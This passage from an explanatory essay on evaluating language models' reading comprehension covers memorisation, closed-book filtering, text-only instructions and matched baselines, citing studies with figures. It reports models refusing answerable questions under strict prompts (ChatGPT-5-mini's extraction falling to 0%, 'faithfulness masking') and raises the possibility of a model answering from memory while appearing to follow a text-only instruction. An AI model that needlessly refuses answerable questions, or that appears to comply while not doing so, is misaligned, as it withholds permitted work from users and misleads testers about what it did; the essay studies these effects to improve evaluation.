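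Extraction experiments give more direct evidence, at least for exact wording, since prompting with a longer opening recovered far more of *Beloved*. A closed-book question contains none of the preceding text.

However, extra text does not always help. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) ran extraction tests on three models with 50,000 passages of web text, using openings of 32, 64 or 128 tokens and continuations of 32 tokens. They then repeated the tests with a related or unrelated document placed before the opening. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability of the exact continuation was above roughly one in nine million.

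Adding a document pushed more passages below the threshold than above it. Some passages became extractable only with the document, but nearly all the changes in either direction involved passages already close to the threshold. Well-memorised passages stayed extractable whatever came before them. Giving the model more of the passage itself had a much clearer effect. For Llama 3 8B, 318 passages were extractable in at least one condition when the model was given 32 tokens of the passage, and 858 when it was given 128.

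For a reading test, the longer openings are the better comparison because the supplied text is the source itself. Like a longer opening, it should bring back more of the wording. The result for added documents is closer to the case where a search program returns pages that do not contain the answer. Satvaty and colleagues also found that putting the passage in a chat format greatly lowered the memorisation they measured. Closed-book questions normally use that format, which is another reason to expect them to miss some of what a model has memorised.

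Models can have trouble recalling facts as well as wording. In a 2026 study, researchers at Google Research and the Technion found that models could recall some facts only after reasoning, that is, writing out intermediate steps first. A closed-book test that requires an immediate answer would count these facts as unknown. The results on the filtered novels are mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0% closed-book without reasoning and 10.0% with it, but reasoning changed the score by no more than one point for the three other models that Du and colleagues ran both ways. If the panel's copy of Opus 4 ran without reasoning, the filter would have removed the questions it could answer that way, which would explain part of the gap between its two scores. Still, a tester who lets a model reason with the text should also let it reason without the text.

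The film results are weak evidence that memory still affects scores after filtering. Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.6% closed-book on the filtered questions, which is about chance. But the films where it scored higher without the video also tended to be those where it scored higher with the full video (a rank correlation of 0.43 across the 61 films). Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked from captions that Gemini had written, also did better on the films where Gemini's closed-book score was higher. Bamman and colleagues conclude that Gemini's knowledge of the films had influenced its captions. However, some films may have had questions with easier answer options, which would raise scores both with and without the video. The models also did no better on films with more search results, and if anything did worse, which is evidence against memory as the explanation.

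The evidence makes the objection credible but doesn't show how large the effect is. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on wording, but most comprehension questions ask about events. A tester can check for the effect directly by supplying the pages that lead up to the answer and stopping before it. For the question about the bonnet, the prompt would include the sisters' arrival at the inn but not Lydia's purchase. If the model gives the right answer after failing closed-book, and the pages contain no clue to it, the text has probably triggered recall of memorised knowledge. This silent case takes more work to prepare than an ordinary closed-book question because someone has to find the right place to cut, so it may only be practical for a sample of the test.

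### What filtering does to the test

Deleting questions also changes what the test covers. Reviews, film versions and summaries retell the main events of a novel and drop the minor ones, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the main events appear much more often in training data. A filter therefore removes questions about main events first. In a test on *Pride and Prejudice*, it would delete the question about whom Charlotte marries and might well keep the one about the bonnet.

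The films show the same tendency. The filter removed 20.9% of the questions about plot but 13.0% of those about setting, which often depend on what is visible on screen. It removed 14 of the 36 questions about representation, a category that includes whether a film has two named women who talk about something other than a man. People discuss representation online, but few of them describe visual details such as furniture.

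Filtering can change how hard the test is, because models find some questions harder than others. In the NoCha experiments, the commercial models got 59.8% of the pairs right when one or two sentences of the novel were enough to answer, and 41.6% when the answer depended on the whole book. If filtering leaves mostly questions about small details that a single sentence can answer, the test becomes easier in one respect and no longer measures whether a model can follow a plot. If the remaining details are scattered or obscure, the test may become harder. In either case, a lower score after filtering is not due only to the removal of memorised knowledge.

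For the novels, two of the checks worked against each other. Du and colleagues wanted questions that real readers might ask, so they kept those whose keywords returned many search results. The closed-book filter then removed the questions that models had learned to answer, which are likely to be the ones that web pages discuss most. That left questions about popular subjects that four strong models could not answer without the text, and these may be unusual in unintended ways.

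A filter also depends on which models are on its panel, because it removes only what those models remembered on that occasion. A model outside the panel may remember different things and keep an advantage. o1 answered 11.7% of the surviving questions about the novels closed-book, against 4.4% for GPT-4.1, which was on the panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the panel but scored 10.4%, so panel membership doesn't fully explain the gap. Gaps this large can affect a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4.1 by 7.5 points with the full novels and by 6.0 without them. Subtracting one lead from the other would repeat the mistake described earlier, but memory could account for much of the 7.5-point lead.

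A panel also goes out of date, because later models may know more about the same books or may have trained on web pages that reproduce the test. Anyone who uses a filtered test with a new model should therefore rerun the closed-book test on that model and publish the result beside its reading score.

Finally, filtering raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that has memorised the book will fail to match it, and the filter will keep the question. If 5 questions in 1,000 have a wrong key and the filter keeps 100 questions, including those 5, the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the questions they kept by hand and found 95 fully correct. A sample question in their paper is about how Toad gets away with the help of an engine driver, but the novel is given as *Oliver Twist*, although Toad is a character in *The Wind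 in the Willows*. That may be only a slip in the paper, but a model given the question with that title might well fail to answer it, and the filter would then keep the question.

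## What the instruction to use only the text changes

A closed-book test can show that a model remembers whom Charlotte Lucas marries, but it doesn't stop the model from using that memory when the novel is back in the prompt. The simplest way to try to prevent this is to tell the model to use only the text. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the remembered answer is still available, and the instruction works only as far as the model complies. A tester can check compliance in conflict cases, where the text contradicts the remembered answer, and in silent cases, where the text gives no answer. Agreement cases can't test compliance, because the model would answer "Mr Collins" whether or not it obeyed the instruction.

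### What the wordings ask for

A text-only instruction can contain up to three requests. The simplest is to answer only from the text. For their test on 103 novels, Du and colleagues asked for an answer "based solely on the full text of the novel". Some prompts also explicitly tell the model not to use its memory. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compared three prompts, and the strictest includes the sentence "Do not rely on your previous knowledge". A prompt can also tell the model what to reply if the text lacks the answer. When Du and colleagues supplied retrieved passages instead of a whole novel, they told the model to reply "NONE" if it could not answer from the passages. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used "I don't know" for the same purpose.

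If an edited chapter says that Charlotte marries Mr Wickham, telling the model to use only the text settles which answer is right. But if the prompt contains only the opening chapter, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model that has to give one must either guess or use its memory. Du and colleagues could leave the "NONE" option out of their full-novel prompt because the novel should contain every answer. A tester who cuts a novel to fit a model's input limit needs to restore that option.

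Du and colleagues also name the novel in every prompt, which makes it easier for a model to recall what it has learned about the book. Leaving out the title would remove that cue, but a model given the whole of *Pride and Prejudice* will probably recognise it anyway.

Other tasks need weaker instructions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also told models to rely on the text first and fall back on memory, or to rely on memory first and turn to the text only when unsure. Neither instruction suits a reading test, because even the text-first version lets the model answer from memory whenever the text doesn't contain the answer. *Task Matters* (2025) sorts tasks by which source the model should use, because following a text that contradicts memory can be right in one task and wrong in another.

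### Early experiments with wording

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues did some of the early work on such prompts in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023). They chose questions that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, could already answer closed-book. They then replaced the answer in the supplied passage with another name of the same type, a method Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2021. Every question was therefore a conflict case, and the correct answer according to the passage was the new name.

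| What the prompt contained besides passage and question | Gave the text's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| The phrase "based on the given text" | 71.9% | 14.4% |
| A general instruction to use the passage | 74.2% | 16.0% |
| Passage presented as Bob's words, question about Bob's opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% |
| Bob's opinion and a general instruction | 79.1% | 7.9% |

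The five extra words cut the number of remembered answers by more than half. The version with Bob did even better without mentioning memory. Zhou and colleagues reason that a factual question has one answer, which a model can give without reading the passage, whereas the passage is the only source for what Bob thinks.

They summarise each result as a memorisation ratio, which is the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered and text answers. It fell from 35.2% with the plain prompt to 9.1% with the last prompt. The ratio excludes replies that match neither answer, and the share of these replies rose from about 9% to 13%. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing remembered answers with other wrong ones.

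Worked examples in the prompt also had a large effect. The ratio fell as low as 3.0% when the example passages contained false answers. When the passages were true, the ratio for the plain prompt rose to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer such examples without reading the passages and then does the same with the real question. A tester who includes worked examples should take them from altered or invented texts.

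On the unaltered passages, replies contained the right answer about as often with the last prompt (90.5%) as with the plain prompt (92.1%). But the share of replies consisting only of the right answer rose from 11.1% to 57.2%. The wording changed the form of the replies far more than their content, which can mislead a tester whose scoring program expects short answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice questions about the news, with "I don't know" among the options. When the retrieved articles lacked the answer, the model chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt. Adding "based on the given text" raised this to 65.3%, and the combined prompt raised it to 87.8%. The model still answered every answerable question correctly. But the questions were about events in 2022, and the model's knowledge ended in 2021, so most of the wrong answers must have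 been guesses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an instruction can discourage guessing, but weak evidence that it can stop a model from answering from memory.

*ClashEval*'s comparison of prompts comes closer to measuring the influence of memory. Wu, Wu and Zou first recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to its own answer with no document, then supplied documents, some with altered facts. The more confident GPT-4 had been, the less often it gave the document's answer. Under the strict prompt, it followed the document more often, and its earlier confidence made less difference, than under a loose prompt that invited it to use its judgement.

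### One false sentence against a remembered fact

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models with questions such as who directed a film or wrote a book. Each question came with a document consisting of a single false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of a film by Gus Trikonis.

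For 100 of these questions, each model saw the same false sentence under two instructions. The first was to use only the document and no prior knowledge. The second was to answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. In a larger set of 450 questions, the models received the false sentence and the question with no instruction. In another version, they answered the question first and saw the false sentence afterwards. The table gives the context-following rate, which is the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence.

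| Model | No instruction | Text-only instruction | Own-knowledge instruction | No instruction, after answering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% | 72.5% |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the instruction is the most powerful variable in the study, since changing it moved GPT-5.5 by 94 percentage points. Nearly all of that change came from telling the model to use its own knowledge. Four of the five models already followed the false sentence at least 96% of the time without an instruction, so telling them to use only the text could add four points at most. It could add more for Llama, which followed the document only 72.0% of the time for the most famous facts when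 given no instruction.

Two tables in the paper give different figures for the text-only condition. One shows 100% for every model, while the caption of the other gives 91% or more. Both can be right if the first table leaves out answers that match neither the document nor the model's memory. In that case, no model would have given a remembered answer in the text-only condition, though a few replies would have matched neither source. The own-knowledge figures fit this explanation. Gemini's 11.8% is 6 answers out of 51, while the second table implies 6 out of all 100. Counted over all 100 questions, the own-knowledge rates would run from 5% to 63% instead of 6% to 71%.

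A more serious problem is that Jeripity Venkata did not limit the test to questions the models could answer from memory. Without the document, the models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the 450 questions correctly. A model with no memorised answer for who directed a film has little basis for rejecting the name the document gives. Many of the questions therefore posed no real conflict between memory and the document, so the document was easy to follow.

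*ClashEval* reports much lower rates on questions that the models had answered correctly without the document. With a standard prompt that simply told the models to use the document, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The comparison is rough, since those models date from 2024 and some of the false answers were absurd, such as a drug dose ten times too high. Still, it suggests that a text-only instruction can make more difference when the text contradicts something the model knows well.

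A fact's fame, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages, had little effect in the plain condition, except for Llama, but had a large effect once a model had answered the question. In this second version, the model's answer stayed in the conversation, and the model was then told that a new source disagreed, given the false sentence and asked the question again. Claude followed the document for 95.3% of the facts in the least-viewed third but only 71.7% in the most-viewed third. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rate hardly changed.

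Telling the models in a single message what they had answered earlier had much less effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, which still followed the document 94.2% and 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata infers that a model sticks to an answer it has actually given in the conversation. That may be right, but the wording may also explain part of the difference, because only the two-message version announced a disagreement.

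This is a reason to ask a reading test's closed-book question and its question with the text in separate conversations. Otherwise the model may stick to its first answer, especially about a famous book. It is unknown whether an instruction to use only the text would prevent this, because the experiment did not test it.

The set-up also differs greatly from reading a novel, because a false sentence placed directly before the question is much easier to notice than one changed detail in chapter 40. Most of the questions concern films, books and other creative works. Some of the false sentences were obviously impossible, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of Rand Paul, a present-day American politician. The paper also cites a result from *Task Matters* in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the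 contradictory text was highly plausible. GPT-5.5 may have set aside Jeripity Venkata's sentences easily in part because they were so bare.

### The instruction with no facts to read

In a silent case, a model that follows the instruction must withhold an answer that nothing in the prompt contradicts. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) measured how well models do this, using 125 questions about a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database of short statements that each link two things, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The supplied facts form a list rather than a story. They come from Wikidata, a large public database, so the models had probably seen many of the answers in training.

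Canedo scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the reply that appear in the correct answer. Recall (R) is the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the reply. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Mr William Collins" and the model replies "Mr Collins", precision is 1 and recall is two thirds, so F1 is 0.8. A reply that shares no words with the correct answer scores 0. The average over all questions falls between 0 and 1, but it is not the proportion of correct answers.

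Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered the questions without being given any facts. They averaged 0.299 when instructed to answer to the best of their knowledge, and 0.035 when instructed to use only the provided facts, with a note in place of the facts to indicate that there were none. A reworded version of the text-only instruction gave 0.019, so the effect did not depend on one phrase. The models could recall a fair number of answers but gave almost none of them when instructed to use only the facts.

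Canedo also gave each model the facts for a different question. F1 was then 0.005 with the text-only prompt and 0.231 with a permissive prompt, which let the models combine the facts with their own knowledge. Almost all of the 0.231 came from questions the models could answer without any supplied facts. Models can therefore avoid answering from memory even when given a text. However, the irrelevant facts must have been easy to recognise, since they were about something else entirely. The opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* are probably a harder test, because they are about the right characters but stop before the answer.

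Given these results, a low closed-book score is not good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if the prompt tells it to use only the text. Suppose someone removes the novel from a reading test, leaves the text-only instruction in place and finds that the model answers 4 questions out of 100. The model may know most of the answers but be following the instruction. For the same reason, a text-only prompt is useless for choosing which questions to delete as memorised.

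### How an unmatched prompt made the facts look harmful

The opposite mistake is to drop the instruction along with the text. Canedo did this in an early version of the study and later retracted the result. The study was meant to test whether supplying facts helped models answer questions that need several links in the graph. For example, finding where a film's director was born takes two links, from the film to the director and from the director to the birthplace.

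The prompt with facts told the models to use only those facts. For the comparison, Canedo removed both the facts and this instruction, which seemed sensible because there were no facts to use. The facts appeared to improve answers to questions with one or two links and worsen answers to longer ones. Canedo took this as evidence that a written list of facts interferes with reasoning over several links.

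Adding the missing condition, in which the models receive no facts but still get the instruction to use only the text, reverses the conclusion. The table shows F1 for the longer questions.

| Condition | Three links | Four links |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, text-only instruction | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| No facts, free to use memory | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| No facts, text-only instruction | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Apparent effect of the facts, instructions unmatched | −0.08 | −0.34 |
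| Effect of the facts, instructions matched | +0.27 | +0.15 |

The two comparisons use the same row with facts and differ only in the baseline. In the unmatched comparison, the replies with facts had to come from those facts, while the baseline replies could use anything the model remembered. The negative numbers therefore combine the effect of adding the facts with the larger effect of barring the model from using its memory.

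Gaps in the supplied facts made the problem worse. Excluding counting questions, the facts contained all the correct answers for only 11 of 23 three-link questions and 4 of 11 four-link questions. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program that collected the facts picked the wrong Alexander and supplied facts about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond. A model that follows the text-only instruction should decline to answer and will score zero, while a model free to use its memory may answer correctly. The unmatched comparison counts that zero as harm done by the facts, even though the model was right to decline.

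With matched prompts, supplying the facts raised F1 by 0.81 for one-link questions and 0.52 for two-link questions, and the gain at three links is also well beyond chance. The gain at four links is uncertain because there were only 12 questions, and 7 of them showed no benefit. The shrinking benefit may reflect a difference between question collections, because the one- and two-link questions come from one collection and the three- and four-link questions from another.

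The retraction also leaves open whether supplied facts can sometimes do harm. When the models could use both the facts and their own knowledge, they scored 0.425 on the four-link questions, compared with 0.545 when they were given no facts. Canedo treats this as unresolved, partly because the two prompts also differed in wording. Testing the permissive wording without facts would settle it, but the study did not do this.

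### Two baselines for two measurements

Matching the prompts avoids Canedo's mistake. If the prompt with the text tells the model to use only the text, the prompt without the text must include the same instruction. The difference between the scores is then the effect of supplying the text. To find out what the model remembers, the tester needs a second prompt without the text that allows the model to use its memory, because the matched prompt forbids it.

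A reading test on *Pride and Prejudice* might produce these invented scores out of 100:

| | Text-only instruction | Free to use memory |
|---|---|---|
| With the novel | 85 | 88 |
| Without the novel | 4 | 60 |

Under the text-only instruction, supplying the novel raises the score from 4 questions to 85, a gain of 81. With neither the novel nor the instruction, the model can answer 60 questions from memory, before any allowance for guessing. Subtracting 60 from 85 would repeat the mistake that Canedo retracted, because the two scores differ in both the text supplied and the instruction given.

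The 81 questions don't measure reading either. Without the novel, the model withholds answers it remembers because it has no text to take them from. Once the novel is in the prompt, the instruction permits the same answers, and the model could give them from memory while appearing to comply. At least 45 of its 85 correct answers must be to questions it can also answer from memory, and the instruction doesn't show whether the model took those answers from the novel or from memory. Matching the prompts removes the effect of the instruction from the comparison, but not the effect of memory.

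Even so, the text-only baseline is worth running because it can expose a model that doesn't comply. If a model scored 40 without the novel under a text-only instruction, and comparable invented questions ruled out lucky guessing, the tester would know that it was using its memory against instructions. A score of 4 would be less informative, because a model that doesn't answer from memory when it has no text may still do so when the text is supplied.

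For their filter on novels, Du and colleagues told the models to answer "based on your knowledge of the novel", which is the right instruction for measuring memory. Measuring how much the novels themselves raised the scores would require another run without the novel, using the same instruction as when the full novel was supplied.

The answers also have to be in the same format. In the text-only prompt, Canedo asked for a line beginning "Answer:" followed by a list of the facts used, while the permissive prompt left the format open. When the models had the correct facts, the text-only prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 if the scoring program was set up to handle free-form replies, and to raise it by 0.039 if it was not. Both differences were statistically significant. Canedo therefore gives no figure for how much the instruction lowers performance when the facts are correct. A tester can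 avoid the problem by asking for a short answer in the same format in every condition and checking a sample of the scores by hand.

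## Where the instruction fails and what it costs

### What conflict cases leave unproved

When the supplied text and the model's memory agree, the model's answer doesn't show whether it followed an instruction to use only the text. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help, because both sources would give the same answer to each one.

Testers therefore measure obedience in conflict cases, where newer models follow a short false text almost every time, and assume that the result carries over to the unedited novel. Spelled out, the argument is:

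1. Under the instruction, the model gives the text's answer in nearly all conflict cases.
2. It could not have remembered that answer, so it took it from the text.
3. It handles a question in the same way whether or not the text contradicts its memory.
4. Therefore it also takes its answers from the text in agreement cases.

The weak point is the assumption that the model handles questions the same way whether the text agrees or conflicts with its memory. Conflict cases can't test this, because the text and memory never agree in them.

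The assumption fails if the contradiction itself changes what the model does. A chapter in which Charlotte accepts Mr Wickham is plainly not the published one, so a model told to follow the text has a reason to read it more closely than the original.

In an experiment by Tighidet and colleagues, contradictions did affect how models answered, but they seem to have confused the models more than they alerted them. The researchers replaced a growing share of the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half the details were invented, then partly recovered, whereas it would have fallen steadily if only familiarity mattered. They attribute the dip to conflict, because a half-altered passage makes false statements about names that the model still recognises. Whether contradictions confuse models or alert them, behaviour in conflict cases is a doubtful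 guide to behaviour on an unaltered text. *Task Matters* adds that conflict does little harm in tasks that need little knowledge and much more in tasks that need a lot, so a compliance rate from one set of conflict questions may not even apply to another.

### Memory as a guide to the right page

Memory can also help a model find a passage without supplying the answer. A model that has memorised the plot of *Pride and Prejudice* can use it to find the scene, roughly two thirds of the way through, where Lydia meets her sisters at the inn on their way home from a visit. It can then read that she has bought a bonnet. If a tester changes the bonnet to a shawl, the model will answer "a shawl" and appear to follow the instruction fully. In an unfamiliar novel, it would have to find the scene without that help.

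In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a model needs memorised knowledge to find an answer that appears only in the text. In an ordinary "needle in a haystack" test, the model answers a question about an invented sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. In their version, the hidden sentence names an author and the author's favourite thing, but the question identifies the author only by a book they wrote. The model has to recall who wrote the book before it can find the right sentence. With three similar sentences about other people in the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.8 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 67.5 on the new one.

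This is easier to observe in search agents, models that look for information by writing search queries, because the queries leave a record. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document. Some of those ideas will have been guesses, not memories. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter sign of memory, which was whether the model named the right answer before any retrieved document contained it. In one existing set of search questions, this happened in 20% of successful runs, even though those runs averaged about 50 searches.

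Agents can need retrieved evidence to answer a question and still use memory to find that evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't, so agents almost never succeeded from memory alone. But the comparison can't show whether the agents that found the evidence were better at writing queries or already had an idea of what to look for.

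A model with a whole novel in its prompt writes no queries, so the tester has no such record to inspect.

### Longer texts

Most conflict experiments use a sentence or a short passage. Fu and colleagues tested what happens as the text gets longer, using questions about people who share a name. They kept only questions that the model answered consistently, 300 for each model. Mistral 7B, for example, described a table tennis player each time it was asked, in five different wordings, what Wang Nan does. They then gave the model either a page that agreed with its answer or a page about a different person, such as a speed skater also called Wang Nan. They surrounded the page with varying amounts of irrelevant text.

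Both models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave the page's answer more often when it matched the answer they had memorised. The gap widened as the text grew, reaching 10 percentage points for Llama. When the two answers conflicted, the share of memorised answers also rose with length, most clearly for Llama, which accepts longer texts.

The models may have missed the page more often in a longer text and fallen back on what they knew, without coming to prefer memory. Falling back on memory gives the wrong answer in a conflict case but the right one in an agreement case, so agreement cases hide failures to find the page, and hide more of them as the text gets longer. If a model scores as well on the whole of *Pride and Prejudice* as on a single chapter, it may be reading equally well or using its memory more.

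The models were small and are now old, and Fu and colleagues do not describe instructing them to answer only from the text. The answer "table tennis player" was also correct for one person named Wang Nan, so such an instruction might have changed many of these answers.

For newer models, the evidence is indirect. *Information Abundance Paradox* (2026) reports that training on longer texts makes models rely more on the supplied text, which would counter the trend Fu and colleagues found. But that result is about the length of the training texts, not the prompt. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) measured how well four newer models find invented facts in Balzac's fiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of them in a text of a million tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 found only 68% at its limit of about 175,000 tokens. If models answer from memory mainly when they miss the passage,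 Claude Haiku would do so much more often than Gemini on a long, famous novel.

### When the page is missing

Questions that the text doesn't answer show whether a model fills gaps from memory. Tighidet and colleagues asked such questions about famous Wikipedia topics and about invented versions of those topics. If the models were filling gaps from memory, they should have declined to answer more often on the invented versions, where they had nothing to remember.

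On questions that called for reasoning, two of the nine models declined significantly more often on the invented versions, by 4.2 and 2.3 points. One declined 5.5 points less often, and the other six showed no clear difference. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that models are more likely to answer when the material is familiar. These figures give that reading little support, since five of the nine models declined less often on the invented versions.

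How often models decline to answer depends heavily on what is left in the text. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that had no relevant evidence with pages that gave only a broader category than the question asked for. For example, one question asked for a particular condition, but the page, about the drug lovastatin, mentioned only "hyperlipidemia", a family of conditions. The table shows how often three small models declined.

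| Model | No relevant evidence | Broader category only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| Granite | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 45.0% | 18.1% |

Many of the extra answers were wrong, and they did not all come from memory. OLMo 2 answered the lovastatin question correctly closed-book, then chose a different condition from the same family after reading the page. The answer options probably encouraged such guesses. In a check on 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact answer when the page gave only the category, and between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers repeated the category.

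Legal questions show a similar pattern. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the passage that supported each answer, along with everything else on its topic, and supplied ten other passages. Four models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when those passages were picked at random. The average across all five selection methods was 81.9%, which implies about 79% for the four methods that used search. Search picks passages that resemble the question, which makes it harder to recognise that the supporting passage is missing.

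A novel with one chapter missing is probably harder still, and clearer instructions may not solve the problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared a plain instruction to answer only from the text with one that added an explicit rule to abstain and one that asked the model to judge first whether the passages were sufficient. Such prompts were not enough to make small models abstain when the passages were misleading.

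A model that never fills a gap from memory may still use memory when the page is present. *LiveBrowseComp* removed from a search collection every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. Without search, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With the depleted collection, they answered only 6.2%. The second figure alone could understate the role of memory, because agents in the same study took most of their search ideas from their own reasoning.

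To build silent cases from a famous novel, a tester needs to know where in the book each event happens. *TimeChara* (2024) tests whether models playing fictional characters reveal things those characters could not yet know. It covers 14 characters from four series of novels and matches dates in the story to chapters. For example, Harry Potter's first Halloween at school corresponds to chapter 10 of the first book. A tester with a similar list would know where to cut the book before asking about a later event.

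### What a strict prompt costs

A prompt that stops a model from filling gaps from memory can also make it decline questions that the text does answer. This effect is hard to measure on a famous novel, because if the score falls under a strict prompt, the model may have stopped using its memory, as the tester intended, or it may have stopped giving answers it could find in the text.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili separated the two by asking about facts they had invented, which no model could remember. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories, to ten lengths for each model and inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten different depths. For each of the 100 combinations, the model answered 30 questions under a standard prompt and again under a strict one. The questions measured three things:

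- extraction: finding a fact that the story states
- inference: drawing a conclusion from the stated facts
- faithfulness: recognising that the story does not contain the answer

Both prompts tell the model to give the most logical answer it can infer when the story does not state one. The strict prompt adds that if the story doesn't even imply an answer, the model must reply "Not mentioned in the text or story." It forbids assumptions and ends this instruction with "Don't make it up." In the table, each pair of figures gives the score under the standard prompt followed by the score under the strict one.

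| Model | Extraction, all lengths | Extraction, longest text | Faithfulness, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 89% → 72% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 99% → 97% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 68% → 67% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 99% → 97% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

Only ChatGPT-5-mini performed much worse under the strict prompt. Its inference score on the longest text also fell, from 88% to 68%. DeepSeek became more faithful, and its overall extraction score fell by less than a point, so a strict prompt does not always reduce performance much.

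The marking scheme gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a needless refusal counts the same as a misreading. On a long text, ChatGPT-5-mini failed 28 of every 100 questions under the strict prompt but only 11 under the standard one, so at least 17 of the 28 failures were on questions it could answer. Its 72% score under the strict prompt therefore understates its ability to find facts in a long text. The strict prompt also distorts the comparison between models. On the longest text, ChatGPT-5-mini led Claude Haiku by 21 points under the standard prompt and by 5 under the strict one.

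A model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score, a problem that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call "faithfulness masking". In a separate trial, they scattered ten facts through the longest text, most near the middle. The strict prompt lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction score from 60% to 0% and raised its faithfulness score from 80% to 100%, though each score appears to rest on only ten questions. When they clustered the facts slightly differently, the model found none under either prompt, so the strict prompt does not explain every extraction score of 0%.

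Neither prompt mentions prior knowledge, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of telling a model when to refuse, not of forbidding it to use memory. Some of the gain in faithfulness may have come from telling the model that "not mentioned" was an acceptable reply. But both prompts ask for answers in the same format, which avoids the problem that kept Canedo from quantifying the drawbacks of a text-only instruction.

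Training a model to abstain can make it refuse more answerable questions than prompting does. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The training raised the model's rate of correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. That low attempt rate overstates the harm for a reading test, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory and so penalises some refusals that a text-only instruction would require.

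A tester should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. It also helps to insert a few invented facts into the novel and ask about them. If a model often declines those questions under the strict prompt but answers them under a looser one, it is probably declining other questions that it could answer from the text.

### Prompts that name the novel

Du and colleagues include the novel's title in their text-only prompts, which probably matters most when the model receives only a few pages of the novel. In one set-up, the model received just three 512-token passages, which might not be enough to identify the book. In another, it could search the novel up to eight times, but it had to write its first query before receiving any of the text. With the title, it could base that query on memorised knowledge of the plot.

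A model can skip the reading because it recognises the kind of material. In an experiment in *The Library Theorem* (2026), a model had to look up answers by fetching pages from a store. When the pages came from an encyclopedia, in one arrangement the model fetched no pages in most trials and produced plausible answers from memory. The paper attributes this to such recognition. A title makes recognition easier, so it may have a similar effect.

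Other prompts leave the title out. The prompt in *Storyline Trees* (2026) refers only to "the full text of a novel", but it also tells the model that it is a literature professor, which may invite outside knowledge. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's prompts describe the model as someone who has read the story carefully and never mention Balzac. Omitting the title doesn't remove every cue, since a question about Charlotte Lucas and Mr Collins identifies *Pride and Prejudice* almost as well.

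To measure the effect of the title, a tester can run the same extracts with and without it. Extracts that offer no clue to the answer give the clearest result. If the model answers more of these correctly when given the title, the title is prompting recall. When the extract contains the answer, a higher score is ambiguous, because the title may have prompted recall or helped the model find the right passage.

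The closed-book test usually needs the title to make clear which book a question is about. If the tester removes the title only from the prompt with the text, the two prompts no longer match. The tester can keep the title in both prompts for the main comparison and add a condition with the text but no title.

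## Altering the text so that memory gives the wrong answer

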